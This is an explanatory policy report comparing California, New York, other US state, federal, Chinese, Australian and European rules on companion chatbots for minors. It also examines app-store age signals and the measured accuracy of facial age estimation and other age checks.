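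Before releasing a new or substantially modified chatbot, the operator must assess the risks to minors and take measures that reasonably mitigate them. The risks include physical or financial harm, severe psychological harm, serious intrusions on privacy and unlawful discrimination. An independent auditor must later examine whether the operator has complied. For existing chatbots, the first audit is due by January 1, 2029, and further audits follow every two years. Operators with less than $500 million in annual revenue, probably including those of most specialised companion apps, are exempt until 2032.

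These audits may not reveal much about harm. They cover an operator's policies and controls, although auditors must also describe how the operator tested its mitigations. The public receives only a high-level summary. The attorney general can request the full report for cause, but it remains confidential. Outside researchers are therefore unlikely to learn from the audits whether minors are better off.

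### Penalties and lawsuits

California prosecutors can seek up to $5,000 per affected minor for each negligent violation and up to $15,000 for each intentional one. New York's attorney general can seek up to $25,000 per violation. She can also ask a court for damages, repayment of profits, or the destruction of unlawfully obtained data and of algorithms trained on it.

If a chatbot broke the rules once with each of 1,000 minors, the maximum civil penalty in California would be $5 million for negligence or $15 million for an intentional violation. Under New York's S9051B, it would be $25 million if each minor counted as one violation, but the text doesn't define how to count violations. If a court counted each unlawful message instead, and each minor had received ten, the maximum would be $250 million. Actual penalties could be far lower.

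Families can sue under Adam's Law but not under S9051B. In California, a minor who suffers actual harm can seek damages, legal fees and a court order, and a parent can sue on the minor's behalf. The harm must result from a breach of the rules on crisis response, safeguards, default settings, notices or chatbot behaviour. Emotional harm must amount to serious emotional distress, and financial harm must exceed $1,000. Failing to determine age or skipping an audit is not itself a ground for a private lawsuit.

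New York's original bill allowed private lawsuits, with punitive damages and a presumption that the chatbot had caused a minor's self-harm. The legislature removed these provisions, leaving enforcement to a single office that must choose among many possible cases. Families can still sue under other laws, as the Raines have done in California.

### One assistant, two users

A hypothetical 15-year-old uses the same general assistant in each state in August 2027. On Monday evening she writes that she has a peanut allergy and feels lonely after an argument with a friend. On Tuesday she asks the assistant to suggest a snack.

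In California, her phone sends the operator an age signal that places her between 13 and 15. Memory is off by default, but the legal definition of memory excludes information needed for a minor's safety, so the assistant could still use Monday's message to avoid suggesting peanuts. It should not encourage her to depend on it when she is lonely, and the session limit would end a long conversation. Her parents could relax these settings or block the assistant.

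Under New York's S9051B, the assistant could sympathise with her loneliness on Monday because she raised it herself. On Tuesday it could not ask whether she still felt lonely, and it might have to ignore the allergy unless she mentioned it again. S9051B sets no time limit, so she could talk to it all night. Her parents could not consent to the banned features for her, even if they thought she benefited from them.

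Suppose a 40-year-old uses the assistant through a web browser and the operator has not established his age. In New York, he gets the same restricted version as the teenager until he passes an age check. In California, he has to complete a check if the operator chooses to determine users' ages. If the operator instead applies the protections to everyone, he faces the same session and daily limits as a minor, and the operator cannot lift them until it actually knows he is an adult.

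Once an at-risk adult passes an age check in New York, S9051B no longer protects him from any of the twelve features, including the encouragement of suicide. He could therefore lose the state's strongest protections by proving his age, though the 2025 law still requires a crisis protocol for all users.

### The other states

Other states have mostly chosen notices and crisis protocols over limits on use. The table shows how often operators must notify users, according to Gluck and Fryc. Most of the notices disclose that the chatbot is not human, but Oregon's periodic notice for minors is a reminder to take a break.

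| State laws | Notice for adults | Notice for minors |
|---|---|---|
| Colorado HB 1263, Iowa SF 2417, Rhode Island SB 2195 | Every three hours | Every three hours |
| Connecticut SB 5, Georgia SB 540, Washington HB 2225 | Every three hours | Every hour |
| Hawaii SB 3001 | No set interval | Every hour |
| Idaho SB 1297, Nebraska LB 525, Oregon SB 1546 | No set interval | Every three hours |
| Maine LD 1727, Utah HB 452 | No set interval | No separate rule |

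New Hampshire's HB 143 has no notice requirement. The entry for Georgia is uncertain because MultiState's *Trends in State AI Companion Chatbot Laws* (2026) lists a notice every three hours for all users and no hourly notice for minors.

A rule requiring reminders can be fully enforced without changing how anyone uses a chatbot. Nobody in the OpenAI and MIT trial used ChatGPT enough on an average day to see a reminder that appears every three hours. Heavy users, for whom lawmakers intend the reminder, could dismiss it and continue. An Oklahoma bill would have required notices to minors every 30 minutes, and California's AB 1988 would have paused conversations during a crisis, but neither of these stronger measures became law.

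The state laws also differ in how they identify minors. Colorado requires operators to estimate users' ages on any publicly available conversational AI service, so its requirement applies in similar circumstances to California's new one. Eichen and Leong report that the Colorado attorney general's draft rules would accept largely the same methods as California's. Many other states follow SB 243 in applying the protections only when an operator knows, or has reason to know, that a user is a minor. MultiState notes that some laws avoid the need to identify minors by applying restrictions to everyone.

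Crisis protocols are the closest the laws come to a common standard. According to MultiState, every companion chatbot law that states enacted in the first half of 2026 requires operators to respond to expressions of suicidal thoughts or self-harm by referring users to help. Connecticut and Rhode Island also cover threats against other people, and Georgia and Washington include eating disorders. Because these protocols generally apply to users of any age, they are also the laws' main protection for at-risk adults.

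Arizona's governor, Katie Hobbs, vetoed a companion chatbot bill, HB 2311, in June 2026. Michigan's SB 760, which would require age assurance and allow private lawsuits, had passed one chamber by November. New York legislators have advanced S7263, which AGG's *Nationwide Wave Ahead* (2026) describes as a ban on chatbots giving advice that only a licensed professional could lawfully give. People harmed by such advice could sue.

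### Bills in Congress

The federal proposals range from banning minors from AI companions to requiring occasional reminders. The GUARD Act, which Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced in October 2025, is the strictest. As introduced, it would require chatbot users to have accounts and prove their age, and would require chatbots to disclose at the start of a conversation, and every 30 minutes, that they are not human. It would also bar minors from AI companions, meaning chatbots designed to encourage simulated friendship, companionship or therapeutic communication. Whether the ban covered a general assistant would therefore depend largely on whether a court thought its designers had that aim.

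Three other bills had made some progress by August 2026, though none had passed both chambers, according to Gluck and Fryc:

- **The CHATBOT Act (S. 4407).** Senator Ted Cruz's bill had passed committee. It relies on family accounts, which connect a minor's use to a parent, and would require disclosure to all users that a chatbot is not human.
- **The Youth AI Privacy Act (S. 4199).** Senator Ed Markey's bill had also passed committee. Operators would have to tell minors that they were talking to a machine.
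- **The KIDS Act (H.R. 7757).** Representative Brett Guthrie's bill had passed the House. Its chatbot provisions are light and centre on a notice every three hours, for everyone, that the chatbot is not human.

The choice between the GUARD Act and the CHATBOT Act matters most for teenagers who use chatbots without telling anyone. The GUARD Act's ban would cut them off if the age check worked. The CHATBOT Act's family accounts would let them continue only after involving a parent, and some would rather stop or find another chatbot. The KIDS Act would change little for them.

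### China, Australia and Europe

China has proposed rules for adults as well as minors. In December 2025, its internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration of China, published draft measures on AI services that imitate human personality and interact emotionally with users. Under the draft, operators would have to remind any user to pause after two hours of continuous use. Minors would need a guardian's explicit consent to use a chatbot for emotional companionship, and the guardian could limit their time or block particular characters.

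The draft goes further in emergencies than the American laws. If a user explicitly mentioned suicide or self-harm, a person would have to take over the conversation, and the operator would have to contact a guardian or emergency contact. Operators would also have to encourage elderly users to name such a contact. Alerting a contact might save someone who would never call a helpline, but the company would need to know whom to call, and the rule could discourage some users from disclosing thoughts of suicide or self-harm.

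Australia's rules focus more on the content minors see than on their emotional attachment to chatbots. In September 2025, the country's online safety regulator, the eSafety Commissioner, registered industry codes that cover AI companion chatbots. From March 9, 2026, operators must protect minors from sexually explicit material and from content that encourages suicide, self-harm or disordered eating, if necessary by checking users' ages. A company that breaches the codes risks a penalty of up to A$49.5 million. The codes do not stop a chatbot from presenting itself as a minor's devoted friend if it avoids the restricted material.

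The European Union has binding rules on AI but no equivalent of Adam's Law. Since February 2025, its AI Act has prohibited systems that exploit vulnerabilities due to age or disability in ways likely to cause significant harm. The Act also requires providers to tell people they are dealing with an AI system unless this is obvious. In a non-binding resolution in November 2025, the European Parliament called for a minimum age of 16 for AI companions, with access for younger teenagers if their parents agreed. Data protection law has had a more immediate effect. Italy's regulator fined Replika's maker €5 million in 2025, partly because the app had no effective age check.

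In the United Kingdom, whether the Online Safety Act covers a chatbot depends on the features of the service. The regulator, Ofcom, said in November 2024 that the Act applied to services where users could share chatbots or their output with others, and to chatbots that searched multiple websites. It said the Act also required strong age checks for AI tools that could generate pornography. A private companion chatbot with none of these features could fall outside the Act, even if its users became attached to it.

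### The dispute over breadth

Business groups mainly object that New York's law would take useful tools away from minors. In *S.9051 (Gonzalez) / A.10379A (Bores)*, a memo on an earlier version, the Business Council of New York State warned that the bill could cover tutoring, language learning and accessibility software. It gave the example of an AI tutor telling a student, "I think you did a great job on that answer." The council argued that students whose families cannot afford private tutors would lose the most. The council opposed the bill, but its main examples are consistent with the law's text.

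Some of the council's objections no longer apply. The early bill would have banned chatbots from using words such as "I" and "me", which would have made almost any conversation awkward. Legislators dropped that ban and the provision for private lawsuits. The council also argued that the age check contradicted the requirement of actual knowledge. The two are consistent in the final law, because an operator has to check a user's age before offering the features and so cannot rely on not knowing it.

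The Computer & Communications Industry Association, a trade group for technology companies, proposed lowering the age threshold so that the law would protect only users under 13, in line with the federal children's privacy law (CCIA, 2026). That would leave more information open to teenagers but exclude Adam Raine, who was 16. The association also warned that a ban on encouraging self-isolation could prevent ordinary public health advice. A court would probably not punish a chatbot for telling a teenager with flu to stay at home, though the text makes no exception for such advice.

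CCIA argued, more plausibly, that strict rules could push minors towards foreign or unregulated companions. It offered no evidence of how many would move, and it has an interest in weaker rules. But teenagers who want a romantic chatbot have an obvious reason to look elsewhere if the best-known products don't offer one. If they switch to one without a crisis protocol, the law could leave them worse off even as use of the regulated products falls.

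Supporters have mostly replied by pointing to the harm. State Senator Kristen Gonzalez, a sponsor, accused AI companies of having "profited from rolling out chatbots to underage consumers" (LaCasse, *New York's governor signs youth AI chatbot safety bill*). The bill passed unanimously, and the campaign group Tech Oversight Project (2026) praised legislators for refusing "to let Big Tech write the rules". These replies explain why the sponsors wanted a strict law, but not how an operator should distinguish encouragement from flattery. Justine Gluck of the Future of Privacy Forum told Levy that it was unclear "where ordinary conversational responsiveness ends and prohibited behavior begins".

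The attorney general could settle some of these questions by regulation. Common Sense Media's *Prohibition on Unsafe Chatbot Features for Minors* (2026) states that the sponsors wrote the bill with her office, so she probably knows what they intended, but she can also add features to the banned list. Operators have little time to prepare, since the law takes effect about nine weeks after the governor signed it.

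Business groups also argued that New York should wait to see how its 2025 companion law worked, which had been in force for less than six months when the Business Council wrote its memo. Waiting would have made each law's effect easier to measure separately. But the earlier law relies on notices and crisis protocols, so even a favourable result would have been little evidence of whether flattery or simulated affection harms minors.

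In California, the objections did more to shape the final text. California Chamber of Commerce (2026), writing for a coalition that included CCIA, opposed the March draft of SB 1119 unless legislators amended it. The coalition supported the general approach of letting minors use chatbots with safeguards, but criticised annual risk assessments, punitive damages and the attorney general's power to share audits with outside researchers. The final text includes none of these provisions. Legislators also tied the privacy and discrimination harms to existing law, much as the coalition had requested.

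They kept the standard the coalition objected to most, which covers severe and foreseeable psychological harm to "a reasonable child". The coalition argued that children vary too much in age and resilience for companies to apply it. It is hard to apply, since the same reply may affect a confident 17-year-old and an anxious 10-year-old very differently. But a fixed list of harms would give operators no reason to look for those that legislators had failed to foresee.

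In October 2025, Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 243 but vetoed AB 1064, a stricter bill by Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan. AB 1064 would have barred operators from offering minors any companion chatbot that was foreseeably capable of certain harms, such as encouraging self-harm. Newsom objected that restrictions this broad might amount to a complete ban. Hardly any operator could guarantee that a language model would never produce a harmful reply.

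Eleven months later he signed Adam's Law, which Bauer-Kahan co-authored. It covers many of the same harms, but operators only have to take reasonable measures against them, rather than show that their chatbots can't cause them. Minors in California can therefore keep using imperfect chatbots, which still have benefits for them and some risks.

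## Can app stores and operating systems supply a user's age?

A phone's operating system or app store can ask for a user's age once and pass it to every app, so that each chatbot company doesn't have to check ages itself. California adopted this approach in October 2025 with AB 1043, the Digital Age Assurance Act, and Adam's Law makes it the main age check for chatbot apps. California's system relies on an age that someone types in, which nobody has to verify. Texas, Utah, Louisiana and Alabama have passed stricter laws that require app stores to verify each user's age and get a parent's permission before a minor downloads an app.

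### How an age signal reaches a chatbot

California's act takes effect on January 1, 2027. Legislators amended it in September 2026, and GovBuddy's *AB 1856* (2026) gives the current text. Suppose a mother in California buys a phone for her 14-year-old son in August 2027.

1. **Set-up.** The operating system, such as Apple's iOS or Google's Android, requires her to enter the age or birth date of the phone's main user. She doesn't have to prove it.
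2. **Sorting.** The operating system places him in one of four brackets: under 13, 13 to 15, 16 to 17, or 18 and over.
3. **Request.** When he downloads a chatbot app and opens it, the developer must request his age signal from the operating system or the app store.
4. **Knowledge.** The developer receives the bracket but not the birth date. The law then treats the developer as actually knowing that he is between 13 and 15, even if it ignores the signal.

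The last step means a developer can't avoid its duties to minors under other laws by not asking users their age. But AB 1043 doesn't specify what a developer should do once it knows a user's age, as the law firm Kelley Drye points out in *California Takes Action on Youth Online Safety*. For companion chatbots, Adam's Law does, requiring time limits and other protections.

The age signal could make the biggest difference for children under 13, many of whom use chatbots that officially exclude them. *Key Developments With State App Store Accountability Acts* (2026), an alert from the law firm Wiley, warns developers that receiving an "under 13" signal may bring them under the federal law that regulates the collection of these children's personal information. Many operators would probably find it easiest to block the child.

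California's attorney general can seek up to $2,500 per affected child for a negligent violation of AB 1043 and $7,500 for an intentional one. Companies that make a good-faith effort to comply are not liable for a wrong age signal. They therefore have a stronger reason to pass the signal on than to check whether it is correct.

A developer must set the signal aside if the developer has "clear and convincing" information that the user's age is different. This exception could apply often to chatbots because users tell them so much. If a phone's signal indicates an adult but the user writes about her fifteenth birthday and her ninth-grade teacher, the operator may have to treat her as a minor. The act counts certain age information from parents as clear and convincing, but it doesn't mention conversations or age inference. An operator that runs age inference may therefore have to act on the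 results, a duty it could avoid by not running it.

### Laws that make the store verify age

| Law | Status in December 2026 | Who establishes the user's age | Parent's permission to download |
|---|---|---|---|
| California, AB 1043 | Starts January 1, 2027 | The person setting up the device, without verification | Not required |
| Texas, SB 2420 | In force since May 28, 2026, during an appeal | App store | Required |
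| Alabama | Starts January 1, 2027 | App store | Required |
| Utah | Starts May 6, 2027 | App store | Required |
| Louisiana | Starts July 1, 2027 | App store | Required |

An early version of California's bill would also have required permission. According to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *AB 1043*, some app stores would have had to get a parent's consent before a child under 16 could download an app. The final act has no such rule.

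Texas requires app stores to verify users' ages by a "commercially reasonable" method and to link each minor's account to a parent's, according to Biometric Update's *App store age verification law back on in Texas*. The parent must approve downloads and in-app purchases. Cobler and Nguyen (2026) report in *Supreme Court lets Texas app age verification law stay in effect* that developers must state which of four age groups their apps suit. A federal judge blocked the law in December 2025. An appeals court later revived it but has not yet ruled on whether it is constitutional.

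Utah was the first state to pass such a law, but legislators delayed its main duties by a year. They also extended it to pre-installed apps and to accounts that predate the law, as Deseret News (2026) reports. Parents of harmed minors can sue, and since the amendments private lawsuits have been the only way to enforce the law. In Louisiana, the attorney general enforces the law, and developers can generally rely on the age and consent information that stores provide. Alabama's law largely follows Louisiana's, but its attorney general can also set rules for how stores verify age.

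The federal App Store Accountability Act, which Senator Mike Lee and Representative John James introduced in May 2025, would apply much the same model nationwide.

Approving a download gives parents little control over how a child uses a chatbot. Consent covers the whole app, so a parent who approves a general assistant for homework also approves it for late-night talks about loneliness. The app store laws require new consent after a "significant change", which in Utah includes new advertisements or in-app purchases but not routine changes to the interface. A new romantic persona might not count unless the developer also changed its terms or privacy policy.

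Parental permission requirements could also matter a great deal to teenagers who use chatbots in secret. They would have to involve a parent to download a new chatbot app, though they could still open a chatbot's website.

### What Apple and Google have built

In 2025, Apple announced its Declared Age Range interface, which lets an app request an iPhone user's age range instead of a birth date. Apple originally let parents refuse to share the range. California's act requires the operating system to answer a developer's request, which leaves less room for refusal. Google's equivalent, the Play Age Signals interface, can return an age range and indicate whether a parent supervises the account. Google designed it to return data only where the law requires it.

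In June 2026 Apple began checking the ages of people who open new accounts in Texas. Tech Times' *Texas App Store Age Verification Active* (2026) reports that developers must build in four Apple interfaces and that existing accounts are exempt. A 15-year-old who gave a false birth date years ago can therefore keep an adult account. Utah's law will cover existing accounts from May 2027, so Apple will need a way to check existing customers' ages.

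Both stores also give apps age ratings, which are based on questionnaires that developers fill in. Apple revised its system in July 2025, replacing its 12+ and 17+ ratings with 13+, 16+ and 18+, and told developers to consider chatbot features when estimating how often sensitive content appears. Google Play uses the questionnaire of the International Age Rating Coalition, which game-rating organisations run jointly. Questionnaires work better for a film or game, whose content is known in advance, than for a chatbot that writes new replies for each user. Developers can test a chatbot for sexual content before choosing a rating, but they will find it harder to rate how likely a lonely 14-year-old is to become attached to it.

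### The browser gap

A teenager who opens a chatbot's website in a browser may never trigger an age signal. In April 2026 California legislators planned to fix this by having browsers relay the signal to websites that must check ages. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *AB 1856* (2026) quotes the trade group TechNet's objection that online services have no "clear or uniform mechanism" for doing this. Legislators dropped the plan that summer.

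The final text closes part of the gap. If the 14-year-old has the app and signs in to the chatbot's website from the same phone, the operator must treat him as a minor there too. The wording probably also applies when he uses that account on a laptop. But if he never installed the app, or opens a second account on the laptop, the operator has no signal.

For these cases, Adam's Law borrows the standard from SB 976, California's 2024 law on addictive social media feeds. The attorney general proposed rules for that law in May 2026, in the California Department of Justice's *Protecting Our Kids from Social Media Addiction Act Regulations*. Under the draft, a chatbot operator could check a browser user's age through facial estimation, government identification or cryptographic proof of age. The operator could also analyse the user's voice, gait or hand gestures, infer age from behaviour or account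 data, or use another method that meets the international standard for age assurance systems. It could not make government identification the only option.

The operator would also have to publish its error rates. The draft gives the example of a method that wrongly passes at most 2% of 14- and 15-year-olds and 15% of 17-year-olds. Users could appeal if the check wrongly restricted them.

The draft rules treat a false birth year differently depending on where the user enters it. If a 15-year-old enters 1990 on a chatbot's website, the operator can't accept it, because the rules don't allow self-declaration. If he entered 1990 when he set up his phone, the phone sends the operator a signal that he is an adult. Under the rules, that signal counts as actual knowledge of his age, so the operator doesn't need to check further unless it has clear evidence that the signal is wrong.

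The difference has some logic, because a parent often sets up a child's phone, and a child who sets up his own may not yet know which apps will restrict him. AB 1043 assumes that an adult enters the age, but it doesn't require anyone to confirm this. An adult who prefers a browser may have to scan her face to get the same access an app user gets by typing a birth date.

The rules may not be ready on time. The attorney general must adopt them by January 1, 2027, but in late November the California Department of Justice was still reviewing public comments. After that, a state office has up to 30 working days to review the rules. Chatbot operators have some extra time, because most of their duties under Adam's Law start in July.

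SB 976 lets companies use age data to comply with that law or "another applicable law", but the draft rules allow its use only for SB 976. The Future of Privacy Forum warned that companies might therefore have to repeat age checks. Read strictly, the draft would prevent a company from using an age check done for its social media feed for its chatbot as well. The attorney general could fix this by adding "another applicable law" to the rules.

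### Shared tablets, false ages and older phones

On a shared tablet, the signal describes only the main user. If a father's tablet signals that he is an adult, his 10-year-old daughter gets the adult version of any chatbot she opens on it. The act excludes liability when someone other than the main user uses a shared device. An operator could do better by offering separate profiles, because it must act if a parent says that a profile belongs to a 10-year-old. But this works only if the parent sets up the profile and the daughter uses it.

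Some parents will enter an adult age so that their child can use a phone without restrictions, and they may not realise how much protection this removes. Under Adam's Law, a parent with a linked account can lift the two-hour daily limit, but the chatbot must still avoid simulating romance with the child. A false adult age removes the time limit, the ban on simulated romance and the alerts to the parent in a crisis. The Texas model makes it harder to lie about age, but a parent there can still approve whatever the child wants to download.

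**A phone or app from before the law.** The operating system must require an age for a new device. For a device that someone set up before 2027, it only has to provide a screen where the owner can enter an age, and it has until July 1, 2027 to do so. If the owner ignores the screen, the phone has no age signal. Most phones in use when the main duties of Adam's Law begin will presumably be older ones, so missing signals could be a bigger problem at first than false ones. Developers must also request signals for apps that people downloaded before 2027 if the developer has updated the app since January 2026. Operators that still can't determine a user's age must use the browser standard or apply the protections for minors to everyone.

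Anyone can download an open-weight model, whose trained parameters are public, and run it on a computer with no company involved in the conversation. California's act exempts operating systems under licences that let people copy, share and modify them, so a computer running Linux sends no age signal. Even on a Windows computer, there may be no chatbot operator to request one. Adam's Law applies to anyone who "makes a companion chatbot available", and a court could decide either way on whether that includes a developer that only publishes a model's parameters. Running a model at home takes some skill and a fairly powerful computer, so few teenagers probably do it now, but none of the age checks described here would cover those who do.

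### Who should do the checking?

Social media companies generally want app stores to check ages. Deseret News reports that X and other platforms welcomed the transfer of responsibility when Utah passed its law. The transfer lets them avoid the cost of checks, the risk of storing identity documents and the loss of users who abandon a check partway. They can also blame the store when a child gets through. Chatbot companies without their own app store have similar interests.

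Apple and Google lobbied against Utah's law, warning of privacy risks. Apple objected to Texas's law because it would require collecting sensitive data from all users, not just minors, according to The Annapurna Express' *Texas enacts law requiring age checks for app downloads*. The objection is fair, since a store can't identify minors without checking adults too. But both companies would also have to pay for verification, and they earn commissions on in-app purchases that parents might now refuse. Google also operates the chatbot Gemini, and California's act requires the company to treat its own apps at least as strictly as other companies' apps.

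Supporters of the store laws argue that a download is a contract, which a child can't validly make alone. In Louisiana Radio Network's *Governor Landry signs App Store Accountability Act* (2025), Gene Mills of the Louisiana Family Forum, a conservative advocacy group, said that the stores already "have the data" and control the point of entry. The contract argument supports parental permission better than a general age check. It also has little to do with harm from chatbots, because a teenager can become dependent on an app that a parent has approved.

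Privacy is the strongest argument for checking age once. If ten apps each ask for identification, ten companies or their contractors handle a user's documents, and any of them could suffer a breach. The Assembly committee adds that many adolescents have no suitable documents. Under California's system, one company holds the birth date and the apps see only an age bracket. Saving money is a weaker argument. The California Department of Justice estimates in its *Notice of Proposed Rulemaking* (2026) that age checks under the SB 976 rules would cost operators with the largest user bases about $83,000 each in the first year, a trivial sum for OpenAI or Google.

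But a shared signal spreads information that most apps don't need. California requires developers in general to request it, so even the maker of a torch app learns when a user is under 13. The act prohibits developers from sharing the signal for other purposes, but a dishonest developer might share it anyway. A developer can also request the signal periodically, and if a user moves from the 13-to-15 bracket to the next one overnight, the developer learns her birthday.

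The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF, 2026), a digital rights group, opposes age checks by both app stores and apps. It predicts that the threat of penalties will push operating systems towards identity checks and face scans, even though California doesn't require them. California's protection for good-faith errors makes this less likely, because a company that passes on the age it received should not be liable if the parent lied. EFF's concern applies more directly to Texas, where app stores already have to verify age.

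The Motion Picture Association wanted developers to be able to tell app stores to block downloads by minors, which would free the developers from the act's duties. The committee rejected the idea because companies could then exclude minors just to avoid legal work, taking the decision away from families. Adam's Law gives chatbot operators the option of excluding minors, and a free age signal makes that cheaper.

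## How accurate are age checks?

The best facial age estimation software is off by roughly one and a half to three years on average. That is accurate enough to tell a 10-year-old from a 30-year-old, but often not a 17-year-old from an 18-year-old. Document checks are more exact, but some users have no suitable document. OpenAI infers age from how people use ChatGPT and has not published an error rate. Operators need these methods wherever a phone or app store sends no age signal.

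### How the three methods work

Age verification usually starts with a photo of a passport or driving licence and a selfie. Software reads the date of birth, looks for signs of forgery and compares the selfie with the photo on the document. If the document is genuine and belongs to the user, the result is exact to the day. A minor can pass with a forged or borrowed document, and an adult can fail because the card is worn or the photo is blurred. Adults without a document can't take the check, so an error rate based only on completed checks doesn't count them.

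Facial age estimation software estimates a person's age from an image of their face, without needing to identify them. The model is trained on photos of people of known age and uses features that change over time, such as skin texture and bone structure. The operator compares the estimate with a threshold. Errors occur mainly because people of the same age can look very different, and poor lighting or a low-quality camera makes the task harder. A few companies estimate age from the voice or hand movements instead, but these techniques are less mature.

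Age inference uses data a company already has. Meta, for example, treats being offline during school hours as a sign that someone is of school age, Fortune (2026) reports. Its software also looks at height and bone structure in the photos people post. Inference can fail when someone's habits are unusual for their age. A 35-year-old who works nights and is studying for an algebra exam may look like a teenager, and a home-schooled 16-year-old who asks about tax may look like an adult. Photos can also mislead because the person pictured may not be the account holder, according to eWeek's *Meta Launches AI Age Checks for Teens Without Accuracy Data*. But a company can repeat the inference as it learns more about a user, while a document or face check normally happens once.

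### Why a small average error still lets teenagers through

Researchers usually measure the accuracy of age estimation by its mean absolute error, the average gap between estimated and actual age in either direction. Suppose software estimates the ages of three 17-year-olds as 15, 17 and 21. The errors are two, zero and four years, so the mean absolute error is two years, but the third 17-year-old would still pass as an adult.

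An age check is better judged by the share of minors it wrongly passes and the share of adults it wrongly restricts. Both depend on the estimated age the operator requires to pass. Many British shops ask for identification from anyone buying alcohol who looks under 25, although the legal age is 18. An online service can also set a challenge age above the legal one and require anyone whose estimated age is below it to take a second check, normally with a document.

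The table shows the effect for software with a mean absolute error of 2.5 years, assuming that errors follow a bell curve centred on the person's true age. The standard deviation is then about 3.1 years. A person who has just turned 17 passes a threshold of 18 if the software overestimates their age by a year or more, which happens 37% of the time. To pass a threshold of 25, the same person needs an overestimate of at least eight years.

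| Bar | 15-year-olds wrongly passed | 17-year-olds wrongly passed | 20-year-olds sent to a second check | 30-year-olds sent to a second check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 18 | 17% | 37% | 26% | Almost none |
| 21 | 3% | 10% | 63% | 0.2% |
| 25 | Under 0.1% | 0.5% | 94% | 6% |

Raising the challenge age to 25 stops nearly all 17-year-olds, but it also means that most 20-year-olds have to show a document. This matters for companion chatbots because they are popular with young adults, who would often have to show a document after facial estimation and could not pass the check without one.

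### What NIST's face tests measure

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) runs the main public test of facial age estimation. Developers submit their algorithms voluntarily, and NIST tests them on photos of people whose ages it knows. The first round, published in 2024, used about 11.5 million photos, according to ID Tech's *No Clear Winner in NIST Age Estimation Assessment*.

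NIST (2026) describes four main types of image:

- **Visa photos**, which American consulates in Mexico collected.
- **Mugshots**, which police took after arrests in the United States.
- **Application photos** from interviews at American immigration offices, usually with a plain white background and no glasses.
- **Border photos**, which immigration officers took with a webcam, often in poor light or with the head at an angle.

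The best-known result is the "Challenge 25" error rate, which *Face Analysis Technology Evaluation* (Hanaoka, Ngan and colleagues, 2024) defines as the share of 14- to 17-year-olds whom an algorithm judges to be over 25. In May 2026 the German company Dermalog had the lowest rate, 0.017, or 17 minors in every 1,000, according to Biometric Update's *NIST biometric age estimation update show demographic, accuracy gains*. The margin of error was 0.010, so the true rate could plausibly be from 7 to 27 per 1,000.

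This is a large improvement on the first round, when rates on application photos ranged from 0.047 to 0.353, according to Biometric Update's *Biometric age estimation graduates with high marks from NIST, ACCS*. Most of the gain came later in 2024, when the French company Idemia reached 0.024, with a margin of 0.011, as Biometric Update's *Age estimation leaders emerge in NIST evaluation* reports. The margins of the 2024 and 2026 leaders overlap, so the best systems may have made little real progress since then.

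The rate of 0.017, or fewer than 2% of minors wrongly passed, applies only to an operator that uses the best algorithm, sets its threshold at 25 and receives photos like NIST's. With a threshold of 18, the same software would wrongly pass many more minors. The rate is also an average across four years of age, and a 17-year-old is more likely than a 14-year-old to pass for 25. It doesn't measure the burden on young adults, most of whom would fall below the threshold of 25.

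The rate is also more than three times the 0.5% that the bell curve above gives for 17-year-olds. The two aren't strictly comparable, because Dermalog's average error may differ from 2.5 years. But if real algorithms make very large errors more often than a bell curve predicts, a high challenge age will stop fewer minors than the algorithms' average error suggests.

Image quality makes a big difference. In the first round, the best Challenge 25 error was 0.047 on application photos and 0.130 on border photos. A selfie taken in bed at midnight is probably closer to the border photos, although phone cameras are better than the officers' webcams. People at an immigration office also had no reason to make themselves look older.

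As a measure for children's online safety, NIST reports the mean absolute error in estimating the ages of 13- to 16-year-olds. In the first round, the error ranged from 2.5 years for the British company Yoti to 5.2 years for Neurotechnology. For comparison, the most accurate algorithm in NIST's 2014 study, which covered people of all ages, was off by 4.3 years on average.

### Errors by sex and region of birth

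NIST also compares men and women from six regions, using region of birth as a rough stand-in for ethnicity. The gaps in accuracy between these groups are narrowing but remain. In February 2026, the lowest mean absolute error for South Asian women was 2.5 years, according to Biometric Update's *ROC impresses in NIST biometric age estimation benchmark, Shufti makes debut*. Three months later, the company Innovatrics brought its error for East African men and women below 3.5 years, the point at which NIST marks a result in yellow.

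Mean absolute error measures the size of an algorithm's mistakes but not their direction, so two groups can have the same average error and be harmed differently. If an algorithm tends to overestimate the ages of girls from one region, more of them will lose the protections for minors. If it tends to underestimate the ages of women from that region, more of them will have to show identification. Hanaoka and colleagues therefore also list the average raw error for each group, which shows whether the estimates tend to be too high or too low.

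The rate at which adults fail can also differ sharply between men and women. Onfido, an algorithm that Entrust submitted in 2026, wrongly restricted 6.0% of women and 12.8% of men. These were among the best results so far, yet men were about twice as likely as women to need a second check.

No age estimation algorithm is best for everyone. *NIST age estimation results show why the best algorithm depends* (Singal, 2026) reports that the rankings change with the ages that matter most, the users' demographics, the image resolution and the threshold. An operator that buys NIST's top-ranked algorithm may therefore not get the best one for its users.

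### Australia's trial

Before its minimum age of 16 for social media took effect in December 2025, the Australian government paid for a broader test of age checks, run by the Age Check Certification Scheme, a British testing company. The testers ran more than 27,000 image tests on 13 companies' facial age estimation products. They also held trials in schools, sent mystery shoppers, interviewed the companies and compared their claims with the results.

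The Age Check Certification Scheme's *Age Assurance Technology Trial* (2025) concludes that companies can use age estimation effectively in Australia and that independent tests generally supported their claims. The best systems had a mean absolute error of 1.3 to 1.5 years. These errors are much smaller than those NIST reported, but the trial used different people and photos, so the difference doesn't show that the software is better.

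The trial also reported that most systems correctly passed at least 92% of adults when they required an estimated age of 19 or more. This rate depends on the ages of the adults tested. If errors follow a bell curve and average 1.4 years, someone who has just turned 18 would fail about 72% of the time, while a 40-year-old would almost never fail. A sample with many 40-year-olds can therefore produce a rate of 92% even if most 18-year-olds fail. The rate also doesn't include minors who wrongly passed. Under the same assumptions, about 13% of people who had just turned 17 would pass.

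The trial found that accuracy was high only outside a buffer zone around each age threshold. If the limit is 18, many of the older teenagers who use companion chatbots probably fall inside that zone. The Age Check Certification Scheme calls it a "fundamental misunderstanding" to expect the technology to enforce an exact age. An operator has to either accept some errors or add a buffer, which means more people who are old enough have to take another check.

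A buffer above the age limit is a small nuisance for a shop, because most customers are well over 18 and many carry identification. It is a bigger problem for a social media service with a limit of 16, because the people just above the limit are themselves minors and often have no suitable document. Chatbots that admit teenagers but exclude younger children will face the same problem at 13.

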